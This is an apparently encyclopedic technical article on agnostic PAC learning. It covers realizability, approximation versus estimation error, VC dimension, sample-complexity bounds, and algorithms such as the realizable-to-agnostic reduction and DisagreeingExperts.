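# Agnostic learning and model selection: learning when the true labelling function lies outside the hypothesis class

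## What a learning guarantee says when no available hypothesis is correct

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule inferred from a finite set of examples will predict new cases. Its central results are guarantees that, given enough examples, a learning procedure will with high probability return a rule that seldom errs. The best-known guarantee assumes that one of the learner's candidate rules is exactly right. Agnostic learning is the study of what a learner can still achieve without that assumption. Model selection is the related problem of using data to choose the set of candidate rules, for example by choosing the number of hidden units in a neural network or the degree of a polynomial. Often there is no reason to think that any of the available sets contains an exactly correct rule.

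### Examples, hypotheses and error

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the setting with a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to learn to predict from colour and softness which papayas are tasty. The newcomer has a sample S of m labelled examples (x, y), where the input x describes a papaya and the label y is 1 if it is tasty and 0 if not. The inputs come independently from a probability distribution D, and a labelling function f gives each one its correct label. The learner knows neither D nor f. It returns a hypothesis h, a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) on a new input from D. The learner cannot compute this error, but it can compute the training error, which is the fraction of the m examples that h mislabels.

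A low training error does not by itself show that a rule will predict well on new data. Suppose the task is to predict whether a papaya is tasty, and a rule stores the sample, repeats the stored label for any papaya in it, and answers 0 (not tasty) for all others. Its training error is zero, but if half of all papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, its error on new papayas is 1/2, no better than tossing a coin. The usual remedy is to choose a hypothesis class H, a fixed set of rules, before seeing any data, and to search only there. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) then returns a member of H with the lowest training error. The choice of H reflects a belief about the problem, for instance that some rectangle in the plane of colour and softness separates the good papayas from the bad, and that belief may be false.

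Kearns, in *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, used a small problem in which one can work out the consequences of a false belief by hand. Inputs are points of the interval [0,1], all equally likely. The class H_d contains every function that cuts the interval into at most d segments, of any widths, and labels them alternately 0 and 1. The classes are nested: H_1 lies inside H_2, and so on. The labelling function, or target, cuts the interval into s segments of equal width 1/s. If d is at least s, the target belongs to H_d. If d is smaller, every member of H_d makes mistakes, and the lowest error available is

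(1/2)(1 − d/s).

This follows from simplifying the target one segment at a time. Changing the label of an interior segment merges it with its two neighbours, which reduces the number of segments by two and adds 1/s to the error. Getting from s segments down to d takes (s − d)/2 such changes, for a total error of (s − d)/(2s). Cutting somewhere other than at the target's own boundaries does not help, because the error varies linearly as a cut moves between two neighbouring boundaries, so it is lowest at one of them. The formula is exact when s − d is even. When s − d is odd, one of the changes must be to an end segment, which removes only one segment, so the best error is higher by 1/(2s). With s = 100 and d = 50, the best error is 0.25.

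### The PAC guarantee and its hidden premise

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, proposed the framework now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. *Understanding Machine Learning* defines a class H as PAC learnable if there are an algorithm and a function m(ε, δ) such that, given at least m(ε, δ) independent examples, the algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with error at most ε. This must hold for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D, and every labelling function f for which some member of H has zero error. Valiant also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, whereas the textbook treats computation separately from the amount of data needed.

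The tolerances δ and ε allow for different problems with the sample. With some small probability the sample is very unrepresentative, for example because the same input was drawn over and over, and no algorithm can learn much from it; δ bounds the probability that the learner fails for this reason. Even a representative sample is finite and misses fine detail, and ε is the error allowed for this missing detail. The guarantee is strong because one sample size m(ε, δ) must work for every distribution and every permitted target, so the user can choose it without knowing anything about D.

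The condition that some member of H has zero error is the realizability assumption. The proof for a finite class uses it at one point. A hypothesis with error above ε labels a random example correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which shrinks exponentially as m grows. A bad hypothesis is therefore very unlikely to fit a large sample perfectly. Under realizability, ERM always returns a hypothesis that does, because the zero-error hypothesis fits any sample and ERM returns one that fits at least as well. Without a zero-error hypothesis, ERM's output may not fit perfectly, and the argument no longer applies.

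In the segments problem, suppose the target has 100 segments and the learner uses H_50. A sample of 2,000 examples contains about 20 from each target segment, so it almost certainly shows all 100 segments, and no function with 50 segments can fit it perfectly. If the user asks for ε = 0.1, no amount of data will help, because every rule in H_50 has error at least 0.25. This doesn't contradict the PAC theorem, which assumes that the target is in the hypothesis class and so guarantees nothing here.

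The textbook definition above makes realizability depend on the actual target and distribution. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) uses a stronger convention, under which learning is realizable only if H contains every function that the target might be. If the target has 30 segments but could have had 100, a learner with H_50 is in the realizable case under the textbook definition but not under the stronger convention.

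### The agnostic guarantee

When no available hypothesis is correct, a learning guarantee needs a different standard of success. Haussler's *Decision Theoretic Generalizations of the PAC Model* rebuilt the PAC definition on statistical decision theory, and Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) named the resulting programme in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*. They chose "agnostic" for its root, "not known", because the designer of a learning algorithm may have no prior knowledge of the target.

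The agnostic definition begins by removing the labelling function. D becomes a distribution over labelled pairs (x, y), so that the same input can carry different labels on different occasions, and the error of h becomes the probability that h(x) differs from y on a random pair. Write opt for the lowest error of any hypothesis in H. A class is agnostically PAC learnable if there are an algorithm and a function m(ε, δ) such that, for every ε, every δ and every distribution D whatever, the algorithm, given at least m(ε, δ) independent examples, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis with

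error ≤ opt + ε.

When some hypothesis has zero error, opt is 0 and the agnostic guarantee reduces to the PAC guarantee. Otherwise, it bounds the excess error, which is the learner's error minus opt, but not opt itself.

An agnostic guarantee can be very weak when the class fits the target poorly. Suppose the target has 100 segments and the learner uses H_2. Then opt, the lowest error achievable in H_2, is 0.49, so a learner that ignores its data and always answers 0, with error 0.50, satisfies the guarantee at ε = 0.01. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie acknowledged that when the target is too complex, even the best approximation in the class may have significant error.

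The guarantee also covers only how often the learner errs, not where. For H_50 and the target with 100 segments, one best hypothesis is constant over the first 51 segments and follows the target over the other 49. Another follows the target over the first 49 and is constant over the last 51. Each has error 0.25, the lowest possible, yet the two disagree on half of the interval. An agnostic learner may return either one, or something between them. Anyone who reads the learned function as a description of the underlying process will draw opposite conclusions about where the labels change, depending on which of the two the learner returns.

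A proper learner must return a member of H, while an improper learner may return any rule whose error is at most opt + ε, with opt still measured in H. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie allow for improper learning in their definition by distinguishing the class that contains the learner's output from a "touchstone" class, which serves only as the standard of comparison. A richer output class can therefore make a task easier without raising the standard.

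### Three ways to have no perfect hypothesis

The labels, the class, or both can make opt positive, and the remedies differ. The natural reference point is the Bayes optimal predictor, which predicts 1 on an input x whenever the label 1 has probability at least 1/2 given x. No rule has lower error. Its error is zero exactly when the input determines the label.

Noisy labels cause irreducible error even if the class contains the best possible rule. For example, two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different, so a learner that measures only those features cannot always predict the taste correctly. In the segments problem, suppose the target has 100 segments, the learner uses H_100, and each label is flipped independently with probability η = 0.2. The target then disagrees with one label in five on average.

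Labels can be free of noise and still come from a function outside the class. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, give the example of a medical scan detailed enough, together with the patient's other information, to settle whether an abnormality is present. Every patient then has a correct answer, but the rule that produces it may be far too complicated for the chosen class. This is called misspecification, meaning that H does not contain the best possible rule. The learner with H_50 and a noise-free target of 100 segments is another example.

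Both defects can occur together, and *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1997) gives a formula for their combined effect. A hypothesis with error e against the clean target disagrees with a noisy label when it is wrong and the label is intact, or when it is right and the label has flipped. Its error against noisy labels is therefore (1 − η)e + η(1 − e), which simplifies to (1 − 2η)e + η. For H_50 at η = 0.2 this gives 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.35. The formula rises with e, so the same hypotheses remain best, but noise shrinks the differences in error between them, here to 60 per cent of their former size.

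| Target with 100 segments | Class | Error of the best rule of any kind | opt | Shortfall due to the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, target in the class | H_100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy labels (η = 0.2), target in the class | H_100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Clean labels, target outside the class | H_50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Noisy labels (η = 0.2), target outside the class | H_50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

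The agnostic definition treats the last three rows alike, which is an advantage if the learner cannot tell them apart. The value of opt alone does not distinguish them. An opt of 0.25 could come from a target inside the class with a quarter of its labels flipped, or from a clean target with twice as many segments as the class allows. A larger class would not reduce the noise in the first case but would remove the misspecification in the second. Seeing the same input with two different labels would be direct evidence of noise, but inputs do not recur on a continuum such as [0,1].

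Theorists use these distinctions when they are willing to assume that a particular case holds. The proof in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) has two cases, depending on whether the best error in H equals the best error of any rule, a condition the paper calls "Bayes-realizable". Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues survey a range of assumptions between the realizable and the fully agnostic, including models with limited noise. The word "agnostic" has also had a narrower sense. The "agnostic PAC model" of Kearns, Schapire and Sellie allows any target function but keeps the labels noise-free. *The Sample Complexity of Agnostic Learning Under Deterministic Labels* (Ben-David and Urner, 2014) opened the question of whether noise-free labels reduce the amount of data a learner needs, and the answer depends on the hypothesis class.

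### Approximation error and estimation error

The last column of the table is the approximation error, the amount by which the best hypothesis in H falls short of the best rule of any kind. It is a property of the class and the distribution, and more data will not reduce it. A learner working from a finite sample will usually miss the best hypothesis too, and the further loss is the estimation error. The error of the rule that ERM returns is therefore a sum:

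error = (error of the Bayes optimal predictor) + (approximation error) + (estimation error).

If ERM over H_50 on the noisy problem returns a rule with error 0.38, then 0.20 of that error comes from noise, 0.15 from allowing only 50 segments, and 0.03 from the limited sample. Some texts combine the first two terms. *Understanding Machine Learning* uses "approximation error" to mean opt itself, including noise, and mentions the other usage in a footnote.

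Enlarging the class can only lower the approximation error, but it tends to raise the estimation error because more hypotheses fit the sample by accident. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues measured the combined effect on the segments problem. They drew 2,000 examples from a target with 100 equal segments, flipped labels at rate 0.2, and ran ERM in one class after another. Because they had chosen the target, they could calculate the true error of each fitted rule exactly. It was high for small classes, which could not represent the target, and for very large ones, which fitted the noise. It was lowest near, but not exactly at, 100 segments. Training error did not show the rise in true error for large classes, since it only falls as the class grows.

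A hypothesis class containing only the Bayes optimal predictor would have zero approximation error and zero estimation error, but choosing that class would require already knowing the predictor.

### Why the learner needs a class at all

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that an algorithm cannot escape the trade-off by making no commitment to any class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version that applies to any learning algorithm A for 0–1 labels and any sample size m smaller than half the number of possible inputs. For each such A and m, there is a distribution D on which some function f has zero error, yet with probability at least 1/7 over the sample, A returns a rule with error at least 1/8.

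The proof averages the learner's error over labellings. Choose any 2m inputs, make them equally likely, and consider all 2^(2m) ways of labelling them. With m examples, the learner sees at most half of these inputs. Fix the inputs it sees, let v be one it does not see, and pair up the labellings that differ only at v. Both labellings in a pair produce the same sample, so the learner returns the same rule for both, and that rule is wrong at v for exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the learner therefore errs half the time at each unseen input. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so its average error is at least 1/4, and some labelling must give it an expected error at least that high. Since the error lies between 0 and 1, under that labelling it is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Hirata's *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (2026) gives this argument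 in a form that a computer can check line by line.

The constants are conservative. If there are at least km possible inputs, for a whole number k of 2 or more, the lower bound on expected error rises from 1/4 to (1/2)(1 − 1/k). On an infinite domain such as [0,1], k can be arbitrarily large, so for every learner there are noise-free problems on which it does barely better than random guessing.

The bad distribution in the theorem depends on the algorithm, and another learner, such as one whose class contains only f, succeeds easily on that same distribution. The theorem shows that success on some problems requires failure on others, and that a learner needs some prior commitment to decide which. It does not show that all algorithms are equally good on the problems people actually have. Because the theorem rules out any algorithm that comes within a small ε of the Bayes optimal predictor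 for every distribution from a sample of fixed size, the agnostic guarantee instead requires closeness to the best rule in a class named in advance.

### How large a class may be

The counting argument requires every labelling of 2m inputs to be a possible target. It fails for a class that cannot produce all those labellings, which suggests measuring a class's size by the labellings it can produce. A class H shatters a finite set of inputs if its members can label that set in every possible way. The VC dimension of H, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

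In the segments problem, H_d has VC dimension d. The labels of any d points on the interval change at most d − 1 times from left to right, so a function with d segments can match any labelling, and H_d shatters the set. No set of d + 1 points can be shattered, because labels that alternate at every point need d + 1 segments. The VC dimension here equals a natural count of parameters, but this is not true in general. For example, a class built from the sine function can have a single adjustable parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

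H_50 shatters sets of 50 points. By the no-free-lunch argument, any algorithm that receives 25 examples therefore has error at least 1/8, with probability at least 1/7, on some target in H_50. The union of all the classes H_d, which places no limit on the number of segments, shatters sets of every size. It is therefore not PAC learnable, even though every function in it is simple enough to write down.

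A finite VC dimension is thus necessary for learning, and it is also sufficient. Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed the mathematics around 1970, well before Valiant defined PAC learning, and Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth connected the two in 1989. *Understanding Machine Learning* presents the result as the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. For 0–1 labels, three conditions are equivalent: H has finite VC dimension, H is PAC learnable, and H is agnostically PAC learnable. When they hold, ERM is a successful learner in both the PAC and agnostic settings. Every PAC learnable class therefore remains learnable without the assumption that H contains the true labelling function, although the learner needs more examples.

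## Empirical risk minimisation and the cost of dropping the assumption

For a finite class, two short calculations show how many more examples ERM needs when no hypothesis is correct.

### A finite class with and without a correct hypothesis

Let H contain |H| hypotheses, one of them correct. The chance that a given hypothesis with error above ε fits all m examples, at most (1 − ε)^m, is no more than e^(−εm). ERM can return a bad hypothesis only if at least one of them fits the whole sample. The union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, puts the chance of this at no more than |H|e^(−εm). Requiring that to be at most δ gives

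m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

Under any distribution, a hypothesis with error above ε is unlikely to fit a sample of this size perfectly. If no hypothesis fits perfectly, ERM has to compare hypotheses that all make mistakes, and its performance depends on how far a training error can differ from the true error.

For a single hypothesis h, chosen before anyone draws the sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives the answer. Each example contributes 1 to the count of mistakes if h mislabels it and 0 otherwise, so the training error is an average of m independent terms whose mean is the true error. The inequality states that

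P(|training error of h − error of h| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2mt²).

ERM picks its hypothesis after seeing the sample, and it tends to pick hypotheses whose training errors happen to be too low. The proof therefore bounds the gap between training error and true error for every hypothesis at once. By the union bound, the probability that this gap exceeds t for at least one hypothesis in H is at most 2|H|e^(−2mt²). A class has the uniform convergence property if, for every t and δ, there is a sample size at which, under any distribution, all its training errors are within t of the true errors with probability at least 1 − δ.

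Now take t = ε/2, and let ĥ be ERM's output and h* the best hypothesis in H. If every training error is within ε/2 of the true error, then

error(ĥ) ≤ training error(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ training error(h*) + ε/2 ≤ error(h*) + ε = opt + ε.

The first and last inequalities use uniform convergence, and the middle one holds because ERM picks the lowest training error. Requiring 2|H|e^(−2m(ε/2)²) to be at most δ gives the sample size

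m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

For 1,000 hypotheses with ε = δ = 0.05, the realizable formula asks for 199 examples and the agnostic one for 8,478.

| Hypotheses | ε | δ | Examples, realizable | Examples, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 199 | 8,478 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 397 | 33,910 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 337 | 14,004 |

In both settings, the required sample size depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so a class a thousand times larger needs about 1.7 times as much data. Halving ε doubles the sample needed in the realizable setting and quadruples it in the agnostic one. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Agnostic Learning and Bias-Complexity tradeoffs*, also rewrites the agnostic bound as a limit on excess error for a given sample, √(2 ln(2|H|/δ)/m). With 1,000 hypotheses and 2,000 examples, this limit is 0.103, compared with 0.005 for the realizable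 bound.

The algorithm is the same in both columns of the table, but the agnostic case requires more data. Someone with 199 examples who finds a perfect fit can trust it. If the best fit makes 50 mistakes, the realizable bound does not apply, and they need thousands more examples. With 8,478 examples, every training error is probably within 0.025 of the true error, so a chosen rule with a training error of 0.25 probably errs on between 22.5 and 27.5 per cent of new cases.

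### Telling two coins apart

A factor like 1/ε² is unavoidable, even though the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, which both discard information.

In the realizable case, the learner can eliminate a hypothesis after a single mistake, and a hypothesis with error ε makes its first mistake after about 1/ε examples on average. In the agnostic case, a single mistake doesn't rule out a hypothesis, because even the best one makes mistakes. Suppose the best hypothesis has error 0.30 and many others have error 0.35. On 199 examples, the training error of each of the others has a standard deviation of about 0.034, so roughly one in fifteen of them has a training error below 0.30. This random variation shrinks only as 1/√m, where m is the number of examples, so m must be of order 1/ε² to make it small compared with ε.

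The argument so far covers learners that compare training errors, but a better learner might use another method. *Information-theoretic lower bounds of PAC sample complexity* (Zhang, 2019) gives a proof that covers every learner. The proof uses two distributions, both concentrated on a single input to which two hypotheses in H give different labels. The label is 1 with probability just over 0.525 under one distribution and just under 0.475 under the other. Under either distribution, predicting the less likely label gives an excess error of just over 0.05. A learner guaranteed to have excess error of at most 0.05 must therefore identify which distribution produced the data.

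Any learner, even one that may return rules outside H, outputs a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to this input, and so guesses which coin produced the data. Suppose a fair toss had picked the coin. For each sequence of labels, the best guess is the coin more likely to have produced it, which is the one that matches the majority of the labels. No learner can have a lower average failure rate over the two coins than this majority vote, so every learner fails at least that often on at least one of them.

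Over m tosses, the number that favour the right answer exceeds half by about 0.025m on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.5√m. A majority vote is therefore wrong about 24 per cent of the time after 199 tosses, and its failure rate falls to 5 per cent only after about 1,080. If the labels were noise-free, one example would be enough. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a general lower bound of 0.5 ln(1/(4δ))/ε² examples, below which every learner fails. At ε = δ = 0.05 this is about 322, which is valid but well below the true requirement. The upper bound from the Hoeffding calculation is too high, at 3,506 examples for a class of two hypotheses.

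As in the no-free-lunch theorem, the bad distribution depends on the learner. Under both distributions here, the labels are almost pure noise and opt is close to 1/2. When opt is small, bounds that take its size into account are better.

### Many coins, and classes of infinite size

The same construction shows how the number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension d of H. Take a set of d inputs that H shatters, make them equally likely, and give each its own coin, with the label 1 having probability 1/2 + 2ε or 1/2 − 2ε. Since H contains every labelling of the set, its best member predicts the more likely label on every input. Each wrong guess about a coin's bias adds 4ε/d to the excess error, so a learner with excess error at most ε must identify at least three quarters of the coins. A sample of m examples gives each coin only about m/d tosses, and identifying a coin takes on the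 order of 1/ε² tosses, so m must be on the order of d/ε². Zhang proves that with at most d/(1600ε²) examples, every learner has some distribution on which its excess error exceeds ε with probability at least 1/4. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a similar bound, but one of its headings misprints it as 8d/ε². The textbook's proof actually yields d/(512ε²), as Kontorovich and Pinelis point out in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (2018).

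Kontorovich and Pinelis also found the sharp version of this lower bound. For every class of VC dimension d and every learner, some distribution makes the expected excess error at least about 0.17√(d/m) once m is large compared with d. They show that the approximation is already close when m/d is fairly small. In the segments problem, any learner that uses H_50 and 2,000 examples therefore has, on some distribution, an expected error at least about 0.027 above that of the best function with 50 segments. Guaranteeing an expected excess error of at most 0.05 on every distribution takes at least about 580 examples.

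The finite-class formula does not directly give an upper bound for H_50, which contains infinitely many functions. However, a computer can store only finitely many of them. A function in H_50 needs 49 cut points and one bit for its first label. If each cut point is a 64-bit number, the class has at most 2^3137 members, and the formula with ε = δ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 1.7 million examples. With 32-bit numbers the bound falls to about 870,000, although the learning problem has hardly changed. Because the estimate depends on the number format, it cannot be the right measure of difficulty.

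A better approach is to count only the labellings that the hypotheses can produce on a finite set of inputs. On 10 points, functions in H_3 can produce 92 of the 1,024 possible labellings, because the label changes at most twice from left to right. On 20 points they can produce 382 out of more than a million. Sauer's lemma, which Shelah and Perles also proved, shows that any class of VC dimension d can produce at most (em/d)^d labellings of m points once m exceeds d + 1. The count therefore grows no faster than a power of m, instead of doubling with each new point.

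This does not finish the proof, because the true error also depends on inputs outside the sample, where the class still has infinitely many behaviours. The way around the difficulty is to imagine a second, independent sample of the same size. A hypothesis whose training error is far from its true error will usually also show a large gap between its training errors on the two samples. Only the labellings of the 2m inputs in the two samples affect that gap. Now pair the first example of one sample with the first of the other, and so on, and swap each pair if a fair coin lands heads. The swaps do not alter the distribution of the data. For any one labelling, they turn the gap into an average of m independent terms that are as likely to be positive as negative, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. The union bound then runs over at most (2em/d)^d labellings, so d ln(2em/d) takes the place of ln|H|.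 The resulting sample size is of order

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The coin argument gives no reason for the factor log(1/ε), and a finer proof removes it. The union bound treats every labelling as a separate chance of error, yet two hypotheses that disagree on one example in a thousand have training errors that rise and fall almost together. A technique known as chaining takes advantage of this. It approximates each hypothesis by a series of others, the first from a small, coarse set and the later ones from larger and finer sets. There are few coarse approximations to control, and although there are many fine corrections, each is small and so fluctuates little. The total cost stays bounded as the approximation improves. Ben-David and colleagues credit Talagrand (1994) with the resulting guarantee for ERM, which is of order

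(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

This matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, but the explicit constants remain far apart. For H_50, the textbook's version of the bound that keeps the logarithm requires about 143 million examples to bring every training error within 0.025 of the true error, far more than the crude count of 64-bit numbers gives. The corresponding bound for the realizable case requires about 109,000. Such bounds are useful for showing how fast data requirements grow, but not for planning a study. Kontorovich and Pinelis remark that calculating the best constant in the upper bound exactly seems beyond current methods.

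ERM compares better with other learners in the agnostic setting than under realizability. For some classes under realizability, every proper learner, including ERM, needs more samples than the best improper learner by a logarithmic factor. In the agnostic setting, as Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy explain in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024), no learner, proper or improper, improves on ERM's worst-case rate by more than a constant factor. Their own results concern how this changes when the bound depends on opt. ERM can also take prohibitively long to find the best hypothesis, which these sample sizes do not reflect.

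### Why one dimension settles both settings

These results explain why the same classes are learnable with and without the realizability assumption. If a class has finite VC dimension, Sauer's lemma and the two-sample argument give uniform convergence, which makes ERM an agnostic learner. An agnostic learner also learns in the realizable setting, and by the no-free-lunch argument, a class that is learnable in that setting has finite VC dimension. The four properties are therefore equivalent.

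The proof is roundabout, however. It uses the learner that works under realizability only to deduce a fact about shattered sets, then builds an agnostic learner from scratch. It also depends on uniform convergence, which can fail in closely related problems. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, recall an example by Benedek and Itai in which the learner knows that the inputs are uniform on [0,1]. The class contains every function that is 1 on some finite set of points and 0 elsewhere, together with the function that is 1 everywhere. Under realizability, the learner needs only one example. If it answers 1 everywhere when the label is 1, and 0 everywhere otherwise, its error is zero with probability 1.

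Uniform convergence fails because, for any sample, the class contains a function that is 1 exactly on the sampled points. If the target is 1 everywhere, this function fits the data perfectly and is wrong everywhere else. The class has infinite VC dimension, so it is not learnable for all distributions. It is learnable for this distribution, but ERM can still do badly. Suppose each label is 1 with probability 0.9, independently of the input. ERM may then return the function that is 1 only on the sampled points labelled 1. This function has zero training error but a true error of 0.9, while the function that is 1 everywhere has a true error of 0.1.

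### Turning a realizable learner into an agnostic one

Hopkins and colleagues replaced the indirect proof with a direct construction that uses the realizable learner. Let A be a learner that needs n(ε, δ) examples when some hypothesis in H is correct. The construction has three steps.

1. Draw n(ε/2, δ/2) inputs without labels, and a separate labelled sample.
2. Label the first set of inputs in every way that some member of H would label them. Run A on each version, and collect the rules it returns.
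3. Return the collected rule with the lowest training error on the labelled sample.

One of the labellings in step 2 is the one that the best hypothesis, h*, would give. With these labels the problem is realizable with target h*, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2, A returns a rule that disagrees with h* on at most a fraction ε/2 of new inputs. This rule has error at most opt + ε/2, however noisy the real labels are. The collection is finite, so the argument for finite classes applies to step 3. With a large enough labelled sample, the rule chosen in that step has error at most ε/2 above the lowest in the collection, so the final error is at most opt + ε.

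In the example by Benedek and Itai, n is 1. Step 2 labels one input first 0 and then 1, and A returns the function that is 0 everywhere and the function that is 1 everywhere. Step 3 then compares only these two functions, instead of the infinite class on which ERM could fail completely. A modest labelled sample in which nine in ten labels are 1 is almost certainly enough to pick the right one.

The collection in step 2 only has to contain a good approximation to h*, which depends on the distribution and not on the inputs drawn in step 1. In general, it will not contain a good approximation to every member of H. Approximating h* alone is a weaker requirement than uniform convergence, which is why the construction also works when the learner knows that the distribution belongs to some restricted family. No known counterpart of the VC dimension describes which classes are learnable in that setting.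 For ordinary classes of VC dimension d, the labelled sample is of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε², which is the bound from the two-sample argument, including the log(1/ε) factor that chaining removes.

The construction can take a great deal of computation. H_3 allows 382 labellings of 20 inputs, so step 2 would run A 382 times. With H_50 and 1,000 inputs, the number of runs exceeds 10^80. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025) builds on the construction to combine many weak rules into an accurate one, and notes that the relabelling step takes exponential time. Hopkins and colleagues argue that no reduction of this kind can be efficient in general unless P = NP, because some classes are easy to learn under realizability but NP-hard to learn agnostically.

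Hopkins and colleagues also show that the equivalence of the realizable and agnostic settings depends on the label set. If labels come from an infinite set, such as the real numbers, one label can encode the hypothesis that produced it, which is impossible with only two labels. A learner could then recover the target exactly from a single example. But a little label noise destroys the code, and they prove that some classes of this kind are learnable in the realizable setting but not in the agnostic one.

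## Sharper guarantees when the best hypothesis is nearly right

The worst-case excess error, of order √(d/m) for VC dimension d and m examples, comes from distributions whose labels are close to coin tosses. In many problems the best hypothesis makes far fewer mistakes, and its mistake count varies less from sample to sample. On 100,000 examples, a rule with error 0.5 makes 50,000 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of about 158, while a rule with error 0.01 makes 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 31. The training error of the better rule is therefore about five times as precise, and a learner needs less data to tell good rules apart.

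### Between the realizable and the worst-case rate

A bound that takes this into account has the form

excess error ≈ √(opt (d + log(1/δ)) / m) + (d + log(1/δ)) / m,

up to constant factors. If opt is 0, the square-root term vanishes and leaves d/m, the rate for the realizable setting. If opt is a fixed number such as 0.25, the square-root term dominates and has the order of the worst-case rate. The two terms are equal when opt is about d/m, so below that level a learner does about as well as if some hypothesis were perfect.

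If d = 10, m = 100,000 and opt = 0.01, then, ignoring constants and δ, the square-root term is √(0.01 × 10/100,000) = 0.001 and the d/m term is 0.0001. The worst-case rate, √(10/100,000), is 0.01. The worst-case bound therefore allows an error of 0.02, twice that of the best hypothesis, while the sharper bound allows about 0.011.

Solving for the sample size gives m of order d·opt/ε² + d/ε for an excess error of ε. If twice the best error is acceptable, we can set ε = opt, and both terms become d/ε, the same order as in the realizable setting. In the example, that means about 2,000 examples instead of 100,000.

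No learner can improve on the expression above by more than a constant factor. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, derive this lower bound from work by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. For every learner, proper or improper, and every value of opt in the usual range, there is a class and distribution for which the excess error is at least a constant times that expression with probability at least δ. Until August 2026 nobody knew whether any learner matched this lower bound for every opt.

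### What a proper learner loses

ERM comes close. Hanneke and colleagues state its excess error as at most of order

√(opt (d log(1/opt) + log(1/δ)) / m) + (d log(m/d) + log(1/δ)) / m,

which has an additional logarithm in each term.

| opt (d = 10, m = 100,000) | Worst-case rate | ERM bound using opt | Best possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0012 | 0.0002 |
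| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0031 | 0.0011 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0068 | 0.0051 |

Hanneke and colleagues proved that no proper learner can avoid the factor √log(1/opt) on all problems. Their construction uses about d/opt inputs, all labelled 1. Each hypothesis outputs 0 on exactly d of the inputs and 1 on the rest, so it is wrong on those d inputs, and the best hypothesis is the one whose d inputs occur least often. A proper learner has to find the least frequent inputs by counting how often each one appears in the sample.

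With d = 10 and 1,000 inputs, suppose ten inputs have probability 0.00085 and the others slightly more than 0.001. In 100,000 examples, each rare input appears about 85 times and each ordinary one about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 10. Because there are 990 ordinary inputs, several will appear fewer than 77 times by chance. A proper learner's best strategy is to put its zeros on the ten inputs that appear least often in the sample, but about eight of those will be ordinary. An improper learner can answer 1 everywhere and make no mistakes.

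The penalty is small in practice. The factor is about 2.1 for opt = 0.01 and about 3.7 for opt = 0.000001. The result matters mainly because it separates proper from improper learners even when no hypothesis is perfect, which the worst-case theory does not do.

### Exploiting two good rules that disagree

Hanneke and colleagues also built the first learner with a provably better guarantee than ERM in the agnostic setting. It distinguishes two cases for the near-optimal hypotheses, those that ERM might plausibly return. If they all give nearly the same predictions, their training errors rise and fall together, and ERM picks among them reliably. If two of them disagree substantially, choosing well is harder.

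Disagreement is informative, however, because there are only two labels. Suppose two rules each have error 0.01 and give different answers on 0.4 per cent of inputs. On each of those inputs exactly one rule is wrong. The two errors sum to 0.02, of which the disagreements account for 0.004, so both rules are wrong together on only 0.8 per cent of inputs. Where the rules agree, their error is thus about 0.008 instead of 0.01, and the learning problem there has become easier. The algorithm, DisagreeingExperts, repeats this step:

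1. Split the sample into thirds, and use the lowest training error on the first third as a rough estimate of opt.
2. Divide half of the second third into batches, whose number is of order log(1/opt) × log log(1/opt). On the first batch, list the hypotheses with nearly the lowest training error, and look for two that disagree on a large enough share of the examples. If the lowest training error is γ, the required share is γ/log(1/γ). Store the pair.
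3. In the next batch, drop every example on which a stored pair disagrees, and search again. Stop when no such pair exists, when the lowest training error is tiny, or when the batches run out.
4. Sort the other half of the second third into examples on which all stored pairs agree and examples on which at least one pair disagrees. Run ERM separately on each group.
5. To label a new input, check the stored pairs, and apply the rule trained on the matching group.
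6. Run ordinary ERM on the second third as well, and use the last third to choose between the two results.

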